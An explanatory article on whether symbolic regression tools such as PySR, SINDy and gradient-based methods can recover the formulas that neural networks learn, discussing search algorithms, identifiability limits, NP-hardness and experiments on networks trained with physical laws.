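# Symbolic regression inside neural networks: can it recover the structure they have learned?

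## What symbolic regression does, and where in a network it can be applied

Symbolic regression fits data by having a computer search for the formula itself, whereas ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line. The computer builds many candidate formulas from a set of variables and mathematical operations, and looks for one that is both accurate and short. Scientists have long done this by hand. Kepler, for example, found his third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, after years of looking for patterns in tables of observations.

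More recently, researchers have applied the same tools to neural networks. A trained network computes a function of its inputs, but it stores that function as a very large set of weights, which nobody can read like an equation. If symbolic regression could convert the network, or parts of it, into short formulas, it would automatically show what the network had learned. Researchers don't yet know whether it can do this, or how much they would need to know about the answer beforehand.

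### Formulas as trees

Symbolic regression programs usually store a formula as an expression tree. In the tree for 3x + 0.2z, the plus sign is at the top, the two multiplication signs are below it, and the constants and variables (3, x, 0.2 and z) are the leaves. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, which is seven here. The user supplies the operator set, which lists the operations that may appear in a tree. It might include only addition and multiplication, or also division, sines and exponentials.

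A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, so most programs return a list, called the Pareto front, with the best-fitting formula found at each level of complexity.

The choice of operators and the measure of complexity both reflect assumptions about the answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the example of the dilogarithm, a special function that is common in particle physics but very odd in fluid dynamics. Counting it as a single low-complexity node might be sensible in particle physics, but in fluid dynamics it would steer the search towards formulas that nobody in the field could interpret.

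### How PySR searches

Much of the symbolic regression work on neural networks uses PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer's paper describes. PySR is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps populations of formulas and improves them by selection and random change. In the settings published in 2023, it starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas each. The current defaults in PySR's *API Reference* are 31 populations of 27 formulas each.

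PySR runs repeated tournaments within each population. For each tournament, it draws a random sample of formulas (12 in the 2023 settings, 15 now) and calculates each formula's loss, a measure of its error on the data. It then multiplies each loss by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity, which keeps the search working on both short and long formulas. The formula with the lowest adjusted loss usually wins, but with a small probability PySR skips it and takes the next lowest.

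PySR then copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may slightly change a constant, swap one operator for another, add a node, delete a branch, or replace the whole formula with a random one. The mutant replaces the oldest member of the population, even if that member is not the worst, which slows the population's convergence on one form. The 2023 version also rejected some mutants that fitted worse than their parents, more often as a "temperature" fell, but this step is now off by default. In a small share of cases (1% in 2023, about 2.6% now), PySR instead performs a crossover, swapping branches between the winners of two tournaments.

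PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically only after many such rounds, because the search can reach some useful formulas through redundant ones. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero, but changing one x to y turns it into x·x − x·y. Simplifying it immediately would replace it with zero and prevent that change. After simplifying, PySR uses a standard numerical optimiser to tune the constants in each formula without changing its tree. Without this step, a formula of the right shape could lose its tournaments because its constants were wrong.

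In the last step, migration, some formulas move between populations. PySR also copies formulas back into the populations from its "hall of fame", which holds the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity. At the end, it returns the hall of fame as the Pareto front.

### Choosing one formula from the front

To pick a single formula, PySR computes a score for each entry j on the front from its loss L and its complexity C:

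$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(L_j / L_{j-1})}{C_j - C_{j-1}}$$

The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss per added unit of complexity, measured from the next simpler entry. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used the highest score to choose formulas for functions inside a network. By default, PySR now considers only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one, and chooses the one with the highest score.

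An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose that the true law is y = 3x + 0.2z, plus random noise with a variance of 0.04. The variables x and z are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the loss is the mean squared error. A search with addition and multiplication might return this front:

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 4.08 | – |
| 3x | 3 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
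| 3x + 0.2z | 7 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| x(3 + 0.01z) + 0.2z | 11 | 0.039 | 0.006 |

Going from x to 3x divides the loss by 51 and adds two nodes, for a score of ln(51)/2, or 1.97. Adding 0.2z only halves the loss and adds four nodes, for a score of ln(2)/4, or 0.17. Score alone would therefore select 3x, even though the search also found the true law. The filter prevents this here because its limit of 1.5 × 0.039, or about 0.059, excludes 3x. Of the two remaining formulas, the true law has the higher score.

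If the law stays the same but the noise variance grows to 0.16, the last three losses become 0.20, 0.16 and roughly 0.156, so 3x falls within the limit of 0.234 and wins even under the default rule. The demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* uses noiseless data generated from a law with a squared term, a cosine and a constant. The full law fits the data exactly, so its score is infinite. The squared term alone has the second-highest score, 1.26, and would win by score alone if noise raised the full law's loss above roughly 0.02. The default filter would still exclude the squared term at that noise level, because its loss is about 3.4.

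The rule can also pick a formula that is too long. A logarithm depends on ratios, so reducing a negligible error a thousandfold counts for more than the step from x to 3x did. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) fitted formulas to a small language model's answers to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct equation was on the front, but a more complicated one scored higher. They interpret the extra terms as a sign of systematic errors in the model. That may well be right, but the score alone cannot distinguish a real quirk of the model from overfitting to the sample, so it is safer to examine the whole front.

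### Sparse regression on a fixed library

A different method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), avoids the open-ended search. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, designed it for systems that change over time. The user records the state of a system at many moments, together with its rates of change, and writes down a library of candidate terms such as 1, x, y, x² and xy. SINDy then looks for a set of coefficients, most of them zero, with which the library terms add up to the observed rates of change:

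$$\dot{\mathbf{X}} = \Theta(\mathbf{X})\,\Xi$$

Here Θ(X) holds the value of every library term at every moment, and Ξ holds the coefficients. The algorithm fits all the coefficients by least squares, sets those smaller than a threshold λ to zero, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats until the set of surviving terms stops changing. One test case is the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables whose equations contain seven terms in all, each a variable or a product of two variables.

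Brunton and colleagues say their only assumption about the structure of the model is sparsity, meaning that only a few terms are important. In practice, the library is a second assumption. According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can find the governing equations provided the user has measured the right variables and the library is rich enough to express those equations. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) adds that the choice of library typically reflects some knowledge of the system. If the true term is 1/r² and the library holds only polynomials, SINDy can at best return an approximation. PySR could build 1/r² from multiplication and division without a predefined term, but it would have to search far more expressions. Both methods need the right variables, which is the harder condition to meet inside a neural network.

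### Four places to apply it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a basic layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers their units produce for a given input are called activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest thinking of a trained network as an algorithm whose steps transform these activations one after another.

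Symbolic regression has four possible targets in this setting. One is the raw data, where the formula relates measured inputs to measured outputs and no network is involved. Another is the whole network's output, where the researcher fits a formula to the network's predictions. These predictions carry no measurement noise, and the researcher can generate as many as the search needs. For example, Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points, with the governing differential equation built into the training. PySR then recovered the exact solutions from extra points that the networks supplied.

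A researcher can also fit a formula to the inputs and outputs of one component. SymTorch, developed by Tan and colleagues, wraps a chosen part of a network, records its inputs and outputs, and passes them to PySR. This can help a lot when the architecture separates a problem into simple pieces, because searching for two short formulas one at a time is much easier than searching for their combination. Cranmer and colleagues extracted force laws from networks of this kind. But the inputs to a component deep in a network are themselves activations, so a short formula in terms of unit 17 and unit 40 explains little until somebody works out what those units represent.

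The remaining target is a hidden variable, which is one activation or a combination of several. Symbolic regression expresses it as a function of known inputs, so the formula uses terms a person already understands, such as masses and distances. The formula describes what the network has computed by that point, but not how later layers use it.

A formula that fits the data may not describe how a network computes its answers. For addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2, symbolic regression on the raw data would ideally return a very short formula. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned this kind of addition and got the same answers by a different method, based on Fourier transforms (sines and cosines of the inputs). Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. A network may also have learned the law behind the data only approximately, or only over the range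 of its training data.

### Four standards of success

Fit, the weakest standard, is how closely the formula's values match the target, ideally on examples held back from the search. A common measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the formula accounts for. In the invented example, 3x has an R² of 0.99 even though it leaves out one of the two variables in the law.

Exact recovery can be used as a standard when the experimenters chose the underlying law and can compare the returned formula with it. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports fit and exact recovery separately, as the share of equations with R² above 0.999 and the share for which a symbolic check finds the returned formula equivalent to the true one. Exact recovery is hard even on raw data with named variables. *ERBench* (2026) tested six programs and found that PySR recovered about 30% of the equations and the other five almost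 none. PySR recovered nearly all equations with one to three operators, but its recovery rate fell as complexity and noise increased.

Results were better on Cranmer's own benchmark, where PySR found seven of nine historical laws in all five attempts at each but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. However, Cranmer was testing his own program, and he counted a success whenever the true law appeared anywhere on the front. He judged this by eye because automated checks often went wrong. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) say in *Call for Action* that benchmarking remains difficult because algorithms, datasets and criteria vary so much, and recovery rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

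In the substitution test, the experimenter replaces a component of the network with the formula and measures how the network's behaviour changes. The test needs a control, because some components matter so little that deleting them does almost no harm. Tan and colleagues included one when they replaced layers of a language model. A formula that passes reproduces what the rest of the network needs from the component on the inputs tested, but it may compute the result by different steps.

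An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from outside the range used in training or fitting. Cranmer and colleagues held out the densest fifth of their examples in a problem about dark matter, trained a network on the rest and extracted a formula from it. On the held-out examples, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula therefore predicted the simulation better than the network did, but it did worse as a description of the network, because the two disagreed most where the network went wrong. Anyone reporting an out-of-distribution test therefore has to state whether it compares the formula with the world or with the network.

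### Why researchers want automation

Developers design the process that trains a network but, according to Sharkey and colleagues, almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Better understanding would help people monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, correct them, and predict what they will do in new situations. It might also let scientists learn from networks that outperform existing theory, for instance at predicting protein structure.

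Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. They list automating such steps among the field's open problems. Symbolic regression could automate the description of any part whose function has a short formula, and the substitution test is a way to check the result. But symbolic regression does not decompose the network. Single units often respond to several unrelated features of the input, so a program that fits a formula to each unit may be fitting mixtures of features.

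## Why hidden activations do not determine a single formula

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden activations. A short formula may describe a unit in one network even if every unit in the other needs a long one. A unit may seem to mix several features only because of the coordinates in which training happened to store them.

### Changing coordinates inside a network

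Suppose the first part of a network turns the input x into a list of hidden numbers h(x), and the second part, N, turns those numbers into the output. Now choose any invertible transformation T of the hidden numbers. Change the first part so that it produces T(h(x)), and change the second part so that it undoes T before doing anything else. The two changes cancel:

$$N\big(T^{-1}(T(h(x)))\big) = N(h(x))$$

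The output stays the same for every input, but the formulas for the hidden units change. Suppose one unit computes x₁² and another computes sin(x₂). Written as trees, these formulas have three and two nodes. If T rotates the pair by 30 degrees, the units instead compute 0.87x₁² − 0.5 sin(x₂) and 0.5x₁² + 0.87 sin(x₂), and each formula has ten nodes. A nonlinear T can make the formulas much longer.

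Real architectures do not allow every T. In a linear layer, where units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the weight matrices on either side can absorb any invertible linear T exactly. In a layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the weights can generally absorb only a reordering of the units and a rescaling by positive factors. Any other T needs extra layers, or enough extra units to approximate it. Ordinary training does not favour short formulas, so the version it finds need not be the most readable one that the architecture allows. The equations that one network recovered from Lorenz data looked familiar only after researchers changed coordinates. Other researchers normalise the weights of recurrent networks to remove part of the freedom in T.

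Anyone with a trained network can compute a hidden unit's value for any input and fit a formula to it, but the formula for every unit may be different in a second network with the same behaviour. Even within one network, it may be better to fit a combination of units than a single one, and the network's behaviour does not determine which combination to choose.

### Looking for independent variables

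A researcher might try to find the right coordinates from the statistics of the activations. If the true variables vary independently of one another, the right coordinates should too. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle to recover hidden variables, or "sources", from mixtures of them.

Whether symbolic regression can recover the structure a network has learned depends on identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) defines a model as identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. In one of its examples, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no algorithm can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ =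 2, however many tosses it uses.

In the simplest form of ICA, the observations are a linear mixture of the sources, x = As, where A is an unknown matrix. ICA cannot recover Gaussian sources with equal variances, because their joint density depends only on distance from the origin, so rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. ICA works if at most one source is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the sources can be found by looking for the least Gaussian combinations. Their order, signs and scales remain unknown, but this matters little for a formula. In the rotated example, linear ICA could recover x₁² and sin(x₂), up to constants, if x₁ and x₂ were independent.

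If the mixing is nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes that these solutions have no trivial relation to one another, so they can differ in much more than the order or scale of the sources.

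*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the Darmois construction, a standard way to build a false solution. With two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, it defines two new ones. The first, y₁, is the fraction of the data with a smaller x₁. The second, y₂, is the fraction with a smaller x₂ among the data with the same x₁. y₁ and y₂ are independent whatever the true sources were.

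For an invented example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Where the sum is below 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \frac{(s_1+s_2)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}$$

and where the sum is above 1 it gives a different pair of formulas. If s₁ is 0.2 and s₂ is 0.5, then y₁ is 0.245 and y₂ is about 0.71. Both new variables depend on both sources. Yet y₁ and y₂ are independent of each other and uniform between 0 and 1, exactly like s₁ and s₂. The mixing here happens to be linear, so a researcher who knew that could use linear ICA and recover the sources. A researcher who allowed any nonlinear mixing would have no statistical reason to prefer s to y, although a formula for s₁ might be short and a formula for y₁ would need two separate cases.

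### The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called disentanglement. In a disentangled representation, a change in one underlying factor, such as the position of an object in an image, changes only one variable. For several years, researchers tried to learn such representations from unlabelled data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general. They showed that if z consists of two or more independent factors and has a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. The pair y₁, y₂ above is one such f(z) for two uniform factors.

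Suppose that a process generates images from z. A second process could generate the same images from f(z) by undoing f first. A method that uses only the images cannot distinguish the two processes. If its representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z), so it must be wrong for one of the two processes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this problem remains even with infinite data.

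The theorem therefore rules out any method that is guaranteed to find the true factors of arbitrary data from unlabelled observations alone, but a method could still succeed on particular data. Real data may have structure that favours z over f(z), which a method with a suitable inductive bias could exploit. Locatello and colleagues stress that success requires both a method biased towards some solutions and data for which those solutions are the true ones. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

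They also tested how well existing biases worked by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models did disentangle the factors well, but the researchers could not identify them without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. An automatic procedure for interpreting networks would have the same difficulty if it needed the correct answer to decide which of its results to trust.

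A researcher with a trained network has more information than these theorems assume. The inputs often have names, and the researcher can change them and compute the exact effect on every unit. This is enough to fit a formula to any chosen unit, but it does not determine which coordinates to use, because T and its inverse cancel for every input.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The most common remedy is to observe an additional variable u, such as the time, the previous state of the system, or a class label. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that such a variable can make the nonlinear problem identifiable. The sources must be independent once u is fixed, and their distributions must vary enough with u. To recover the sources, a network learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from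 pairs in which u is random.

In the example with s and y, suppose that small values of s₁ become more common at night, while s₂ behaves as before. Within the night data, s₁ and s₂ are still independent, but y₁ and y₂ no longer are, so the researcher can reject y.

Other remedies restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with two sources and a conformal mixing function, which preserves angles, the solution is unique up to a rotation. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* requires each source's effect on the observations to be perpendicular to the effects of the others. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), this restriction excludes the Darmois solutions without an auxiliary variable, but nobody has shown that it gives full identifiability.

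None of these assumptions comes from the activations, so the researcher has to know separately, for instance, that the sources are independent given the time of day or that their effects are perpendicular. Even then, the auxiliary-variable results don't determine the order of the sources, and they recover each source only up to an invertible function of that source alone. A method might return the cube or the logarithm of a distance instead of the distance. This leaves much less uncertainty than an arbitrary mixture of the sources would, but it still changes the formula that symbolic regression has to find.

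### The cost of searching

Poor coordinates also make the search more expensive, because they make formulas longer. For formulas with k operators, each taking two inputs, the number of possible trees is

$$\text{Catalan}(k) \times b^{k} \times L^{k+1}$$

where b is the number of operator types and L is the number of variables or constants that may appear as leaves. The Catalan number counts the possible shapes of the tree. With five operators there are 42 shapes. If the user allows four operator types and five leaf symbols, the count is 42 × 4⁵ × 5⁶, or 672 million. Some of these trees are duplicates, such as x + y and y + x, but constants with arbitrary values would add many more.

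A computer that checks a million trees per second could check all 672 million in about 11 minutes. But if the leaves are 50 hidden units instead of five named inputs, there are a million times as many trees, and the same search takes about 21 years. Each extra operator multiplies the count by roughly 630. Programs such as PySR therefore sample the space instead of checking all of it, so they cannot guarantee that they have found the best formula.

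*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that symbolic regression is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The proof starts from one of those problems, unbounded subset sum, which asks whether numbers from a given list of whole numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up exactly to a target. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, you can make 44 (four sixes and a twenty) but not 43.

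Virgolin and Pissis turned the subset-sum problem into symbolic regression with a single data point. The inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20, the output is the target, and addition is the only operator. Every formula is then a sum of inputs, such as x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃, and a formula with zero error exists exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. A fast algorithm that always found the best formula would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. If formulas may also include a free constant, the argument still works, because adding a second data point where every input and the output are zero forces the constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reached the same conclusion by representing the space of expressions as a graph.

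The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that the formulas inside a network are hard to find. It rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe. It does not show that laws of physics resemble the difficult instances, or that an approximate answer is hard to obtain. The proof also puts no limit on a formula's length, whereas a formula has to be short to be useful to a reader. If the user caps the number of operators, the number of expression trees grows only as a fixed power of the number of leaf symbols. That power may still be too large in practice, but NP-hardness is compatible with PySR's near-perfect recovery of equations with one to three operators in the *ERBench* tests.

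### Fitting gradients instead of values

The method in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) removes part of the uncertainty about coordinates and also shortens the formula. It considers a unit that computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a short formula for the concept the network has learned and φ is an invertible function of one variable that may have no simple formula. Ordinary symbolic regression would have to fit φ and g together, but Wetzel's method finds g even when φ is unknown.

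It uses the gradient, which is the list of rates at which a function changes as each input changes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x) = \varphi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

The factor φ′(g(x)) is a single number, so it can change the length of g's gradient but not its direction, except to reverse it if φ is decreasing. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect on length.

At the point (3, 4), the function g = x₁² + x₂² has gradient (2x₁, 2x₂) = (6, 8), which has length 10, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The unit might compute a sigmoid of g, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At this point g is 25, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient shrinks to about 0.00000000001 times (6, 8) but keeps the same direction, (0.6, 0.8).

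The next step is to search for a formula whose gradient has the same direction as the unit's gradient at every data point. The loss is the mean squared distance between the two directions. In the example, the gradient of x₁ + x₂ has the direction (0.71, 0.71) everywhere, which gives a loss of 0.02 at (3, 4) but 0.59 at (1, 0). The formula x₁² + x₂² has a loss of zero at both points. Wetzel modified PySR's search engine to use this loss.

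Very flat regions cause numerical errors, so Wetzel removes the final sigmoid from a classifier before computing gradients. He also discards points where the classifier's output is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, a rule that would exclude the point (3, 4) in the example.

Wetzel also argues the converse, that two functions whose gradients always have the same direction must be invertible functions of each other. His proof assumes smooth functions on a closed, bounded region without holes, but these assumptions are not quite sufficient. If g is x₁², a unit that computes x₁² for positive x₁ and x₁⁴ for negative x₁ has gradients in the same direction as g everywhere. But g is 4 at both x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2, while the unit's value is 4 at the first and 16 at the second, so the unit is not a function of g. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with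 Symbolic Gradients*, acknowledge that the search could return a formula that is correct only up to a piecewise transformation of this kind, though they did not see it happen.

### Experiments with symbolic gradients

Wetzel first tested the method on classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. He sampled 10,000 points for each problem, divided them into two classes by a known rule, and added 1% noise. The search could use the four arithmetic operations, sines and exponentials, in formulas of up to 30 nodes. In six of the problems, a single formula defined the boundary between the classes:

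| True rule | Formula from the network's gradients |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after a further transformation |
| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

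Wetzel counts four of these as exact in form and two as good approximations. Squaring and rescaling the formula for the second rule gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true expression, although the formula itself looks wrong. (The paper prints a minus sign before 0.712, but this square requires a plus.) Squaring is invertible only if 0.712x₁ + x₂ keeps the same sign over the data. Wetzel could recognise the resemblance because he knew the rule.

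For the last rule, the search returned a subtraction instead of a division. Wetzel suggests that it found a Taylor approximation, a polynomial that matches the ratio over a limited range. The network may also have learned the difference itself, in which case the formula describes the network correctly. The ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the difference is greater than 0, so both formulas define the same boundary and the class labels do not favour the ratio.

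Fitting a formula directly to the class labels, without a network, recovered three of the six rules. Wetzel suggests several reasons for the gap, including that the direct search gets an error signal only from points that violate the boundary, whereas the gradients provide information at every point.

A seventh problem shows more clearly how fitting the data differs from interpreting the network. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both greater than 1, and in the other, both were less than 1, so either product alone classifies every point. Fitting the data directly returned x₁x₂, but the network's gradients gave x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's values before the sigmoid correlated very strongly with this sum and only weakly with either product, so x₁x₂ would have misdescribed the network.

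Patel and Wetzel then applied the method to a hidden unit in networks with no numerical target to predict. They used Siamese networks, which consist of copies of one network that share weights. The copies receive three examples, two of which belong together. Training moves the outputs for the matching pair closer together and the output for the third example further away. If the matching examples are two moments in the motion of the same particle, the network can succeed by computing a quantity that stays constant along the path, such as energy. Training does not fix the scale or form of that quantity, so the network may compute any invertible function of it.

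Patel and Wetzel report that the method's formulas matched the correct ones in all 12 of their experiments. For a particle on a spring, the method returned v² + x², which is twice the energy. For a more complicated potential, it returned v² + x² + 0.513x⁴, where the exact coefficient of the last term is 0.5. It also found angular momentum, the spacetime interval of special relativity, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix, some of them with the sign reversed. The networks tended to learn the trace, so to obtain the determinant, they gave all three matrices in each example the same trace, so that it no longer helped.

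These results required considerable prior knowledge. In seven of the 12 experiments, the researchers created the matching examples by applying a known family of transformations, whereas other methods try to learn the symmetry itself. The other five used pairs of points from the same trajectory, which an experimenter could often collect without knowing the law. Each network had to compress its answer into a single hidden unit. Some networks learned a polynomial approximation of the expected formula, and the researchers corrected this by sampling the inputs from a wider range. If they had not known the expected formula, they might have accepted the polynomial.

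Patel and Wetzel also chose the formula on each Pareto front that was closest to the correct answer. This formula was often at the steepest fall in the loss, where a rule like PySR's score might have selected it. But in Wetzel's fifth classification problem, the correct formula was on a very flat part of the front, so such a rule could easily have missed it.

### What gradients leave undetermined

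The method cannot distinguish g from g³, because their gradients point the same way wherever neither gradient is zero. For the same reason, it cannot recover a function of one variable, whose gradient can only point up or down, or the threshold at which a classifier changes its answer. Wetzel's solution is to find g first and then fit the unit's values as a function φ of g, which is an easy one-variable problem. Together, g and φ describe the unit completely, but they do not prove that g is the concept and φ the distortion, since g³ with a different φ describes the unit equally well. The search selects g over g³ only because its formula is shorter.

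A unit that mixes several concepts is a more serious problem. In the rotated example, one unit computed 0.87x₁² − 0.5 sin(x₂). Its gradient depends on both inputs, so no function g of one concept has the right gradient, and the search would return something like x₁² − 0.58 sin(x₂). This expression has eight nodes instead of ten because the overall scale no longer matters, but it still mixes x₁² and sin(x₂). The method removes the uncertainty about how a unit encodes a quantity, but not about which combination of units to examine. Wetzel therefore recommends it for units that are already disentangled and for bottleneck layers, where the architecture forces information through a few units.

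### Fitting every layer

An earlier method, SRNet, tries to describe all the units at once. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, fit one expression to each layer in the form

$$h_i \approx w_i\, f_i(h_{i-1}) + b_i$$

where h with index i holds the activations of layer i, f is a formula with a single number as its output, and w and b are lists with one fitted constant per unit. An evolutionary search finds the formulas for all the layers together, and a numerical optimiser sets the constants. Substituting each formula into the next gives an expression for the whole network.

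This form requires every unit in a layer to be a scaled and shifted copy of the same formula, so SRNet treats each layer as if it carried only one number. If one unit computes x₁² and another computes sin(x₂), no choice of f can describe both. The first layer's formula also has to contain all the information about the input that later formulas use.

SRNet worked fairly well for Coulomb's law, in which the force is proportional to q₁q₂/(εr²). Its formula for the first layer was the logarithm of q₁q₂/(εr^1.5), which has the right variables in the right places but the wrong exponent on r. The later layers raised this to the fourth power and added a sine, and SRNet had to include both operations because it fits activations directly. In the notation of Wetzel's method, it fitted φ as well as g.

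On another problem, Luo and colleagues trained a network on 2 sin(x) cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1. SRNet's formula for the whole network was approximately 1.69 sin(x), with almost no contribution from y. The average of 2 cos(y) over that range is 1.68, so the formula had in effect replaced cos(y) with its average. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether the network also ignored y. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing such a formula with the network's output to study how far the network is from the real model, but that would be misleading here because the real model is 2 sin(x) cos(y), not SRNet's formula. SRNet could also fit the hidden layers loosely. In one example from this network, three units had activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and SRNet gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

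SRNet composes one formula per layer, so its expressions get longer as the network gets deeper. For a network with three hidden layers, the full expression was too long for Luo and colleagues to print in their main table. SRNet also did poorly on a mushroom classification problem with 22 input features, where its formula was about 76% accurate. MAPLE, a method that fits a separate simple model around each example, reached 98%.

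## Experiments on networks trained with known physical laws

Symbolic regression is more likely to find a readable formula inside a network if the architecture limits what each part can compute. Researchers have tested this mainly by simulating a physical system whose equations they know, training a network on the simulation, and checking whether the formulas they extract match those equations.

### A network with the structure of Newtonian mechanics

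Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions, with forces such as gravity, electrical attraction and springs. They then trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration from the current properties of all the particles. The network treats the particles as nodes and connects every pair.

The graph network had two parts, each an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 300 units. The message function φᵉ takes the properties of a receiving particle and a sending particle, and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages for each receiving particle. The node function φᵛ takes this sum, together with the receiving particle's own properties, and returns the predicted acceleration:

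$$\hat{a}_i = \phi^v\Big(p_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(p_i, p_j)\Big)$$

Here pᵢ stands for the position, velocity, mass and charge of particle i. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces from the other particles add up to a net force, and the acceleration is the net force divided by the mass. The messages could therefore be forces. But the training data contained only accelerations, so the network was not explicitly trained to use its messages as forces.

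Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. The standard version had messages of 100 numbers. The bottleneck version had one number for each dimension of the space, so two or three. The L1 version had 100 numbers, but its training loss included a penalty proportional to their absolute values, which pushed unnecessary ones towards zero. The KL version treated each number as a random variable and added a penalty for departures from a standard normal distribution, which also discouraged unnecessary numbers.

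### Why adding the messages makes them linear

Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and ignore the particles' own properties for simplicity. If one neighbour exerts a force f₁ and sends a message e₁, then φᵛ(e₁) = f₁. If a second neighbour exerts f₂ and sends e₂, the node function receives e₁ + e₂ and has to return f₁ + f₂. Therefore

$$\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = \phi^v(e_1) + \phi^v(e_2)$$

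A continuous function with this property is linear. If messages and forces have the same number of components, and the node function can produce forces in every direction, it also has an inverse. Each message must then be a linear transformation of the true force.

For a two-dimensional example, let the forces be (3, 0) and (1, 4), which add up to (4, 4). Suppose the message for a force (f₁, f₂) is (2f₁ + f₂, f₂). The two messages are (6, 0) and (6, 4), and their sum is (12, 4). The node function can recover the net force from this sum by subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result to get the first component, 4, and keeping the second number, 4, as it is.

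Suppose the message contains the squares of the force components instead. The first components, 3 and 1, become 9 and 1, which add to 10. But two forces with first components of √5 each also give 10, although their total is 4.47 instead of 4. The node function receives the same number in both cases, so it cannot give the right answer in both.

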